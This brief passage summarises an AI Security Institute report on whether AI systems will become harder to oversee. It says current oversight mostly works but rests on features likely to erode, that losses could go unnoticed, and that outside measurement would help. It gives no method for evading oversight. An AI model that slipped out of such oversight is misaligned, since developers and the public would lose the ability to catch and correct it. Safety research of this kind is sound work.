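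The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that today's oversight methods largely work but depend on features of current AI that are likely to erode, and that some of the loss could go unnoticed. A developer already mistaken about its own AI would be especially likely to miss it, so it would help to have outsiders measure how well oversight is working.
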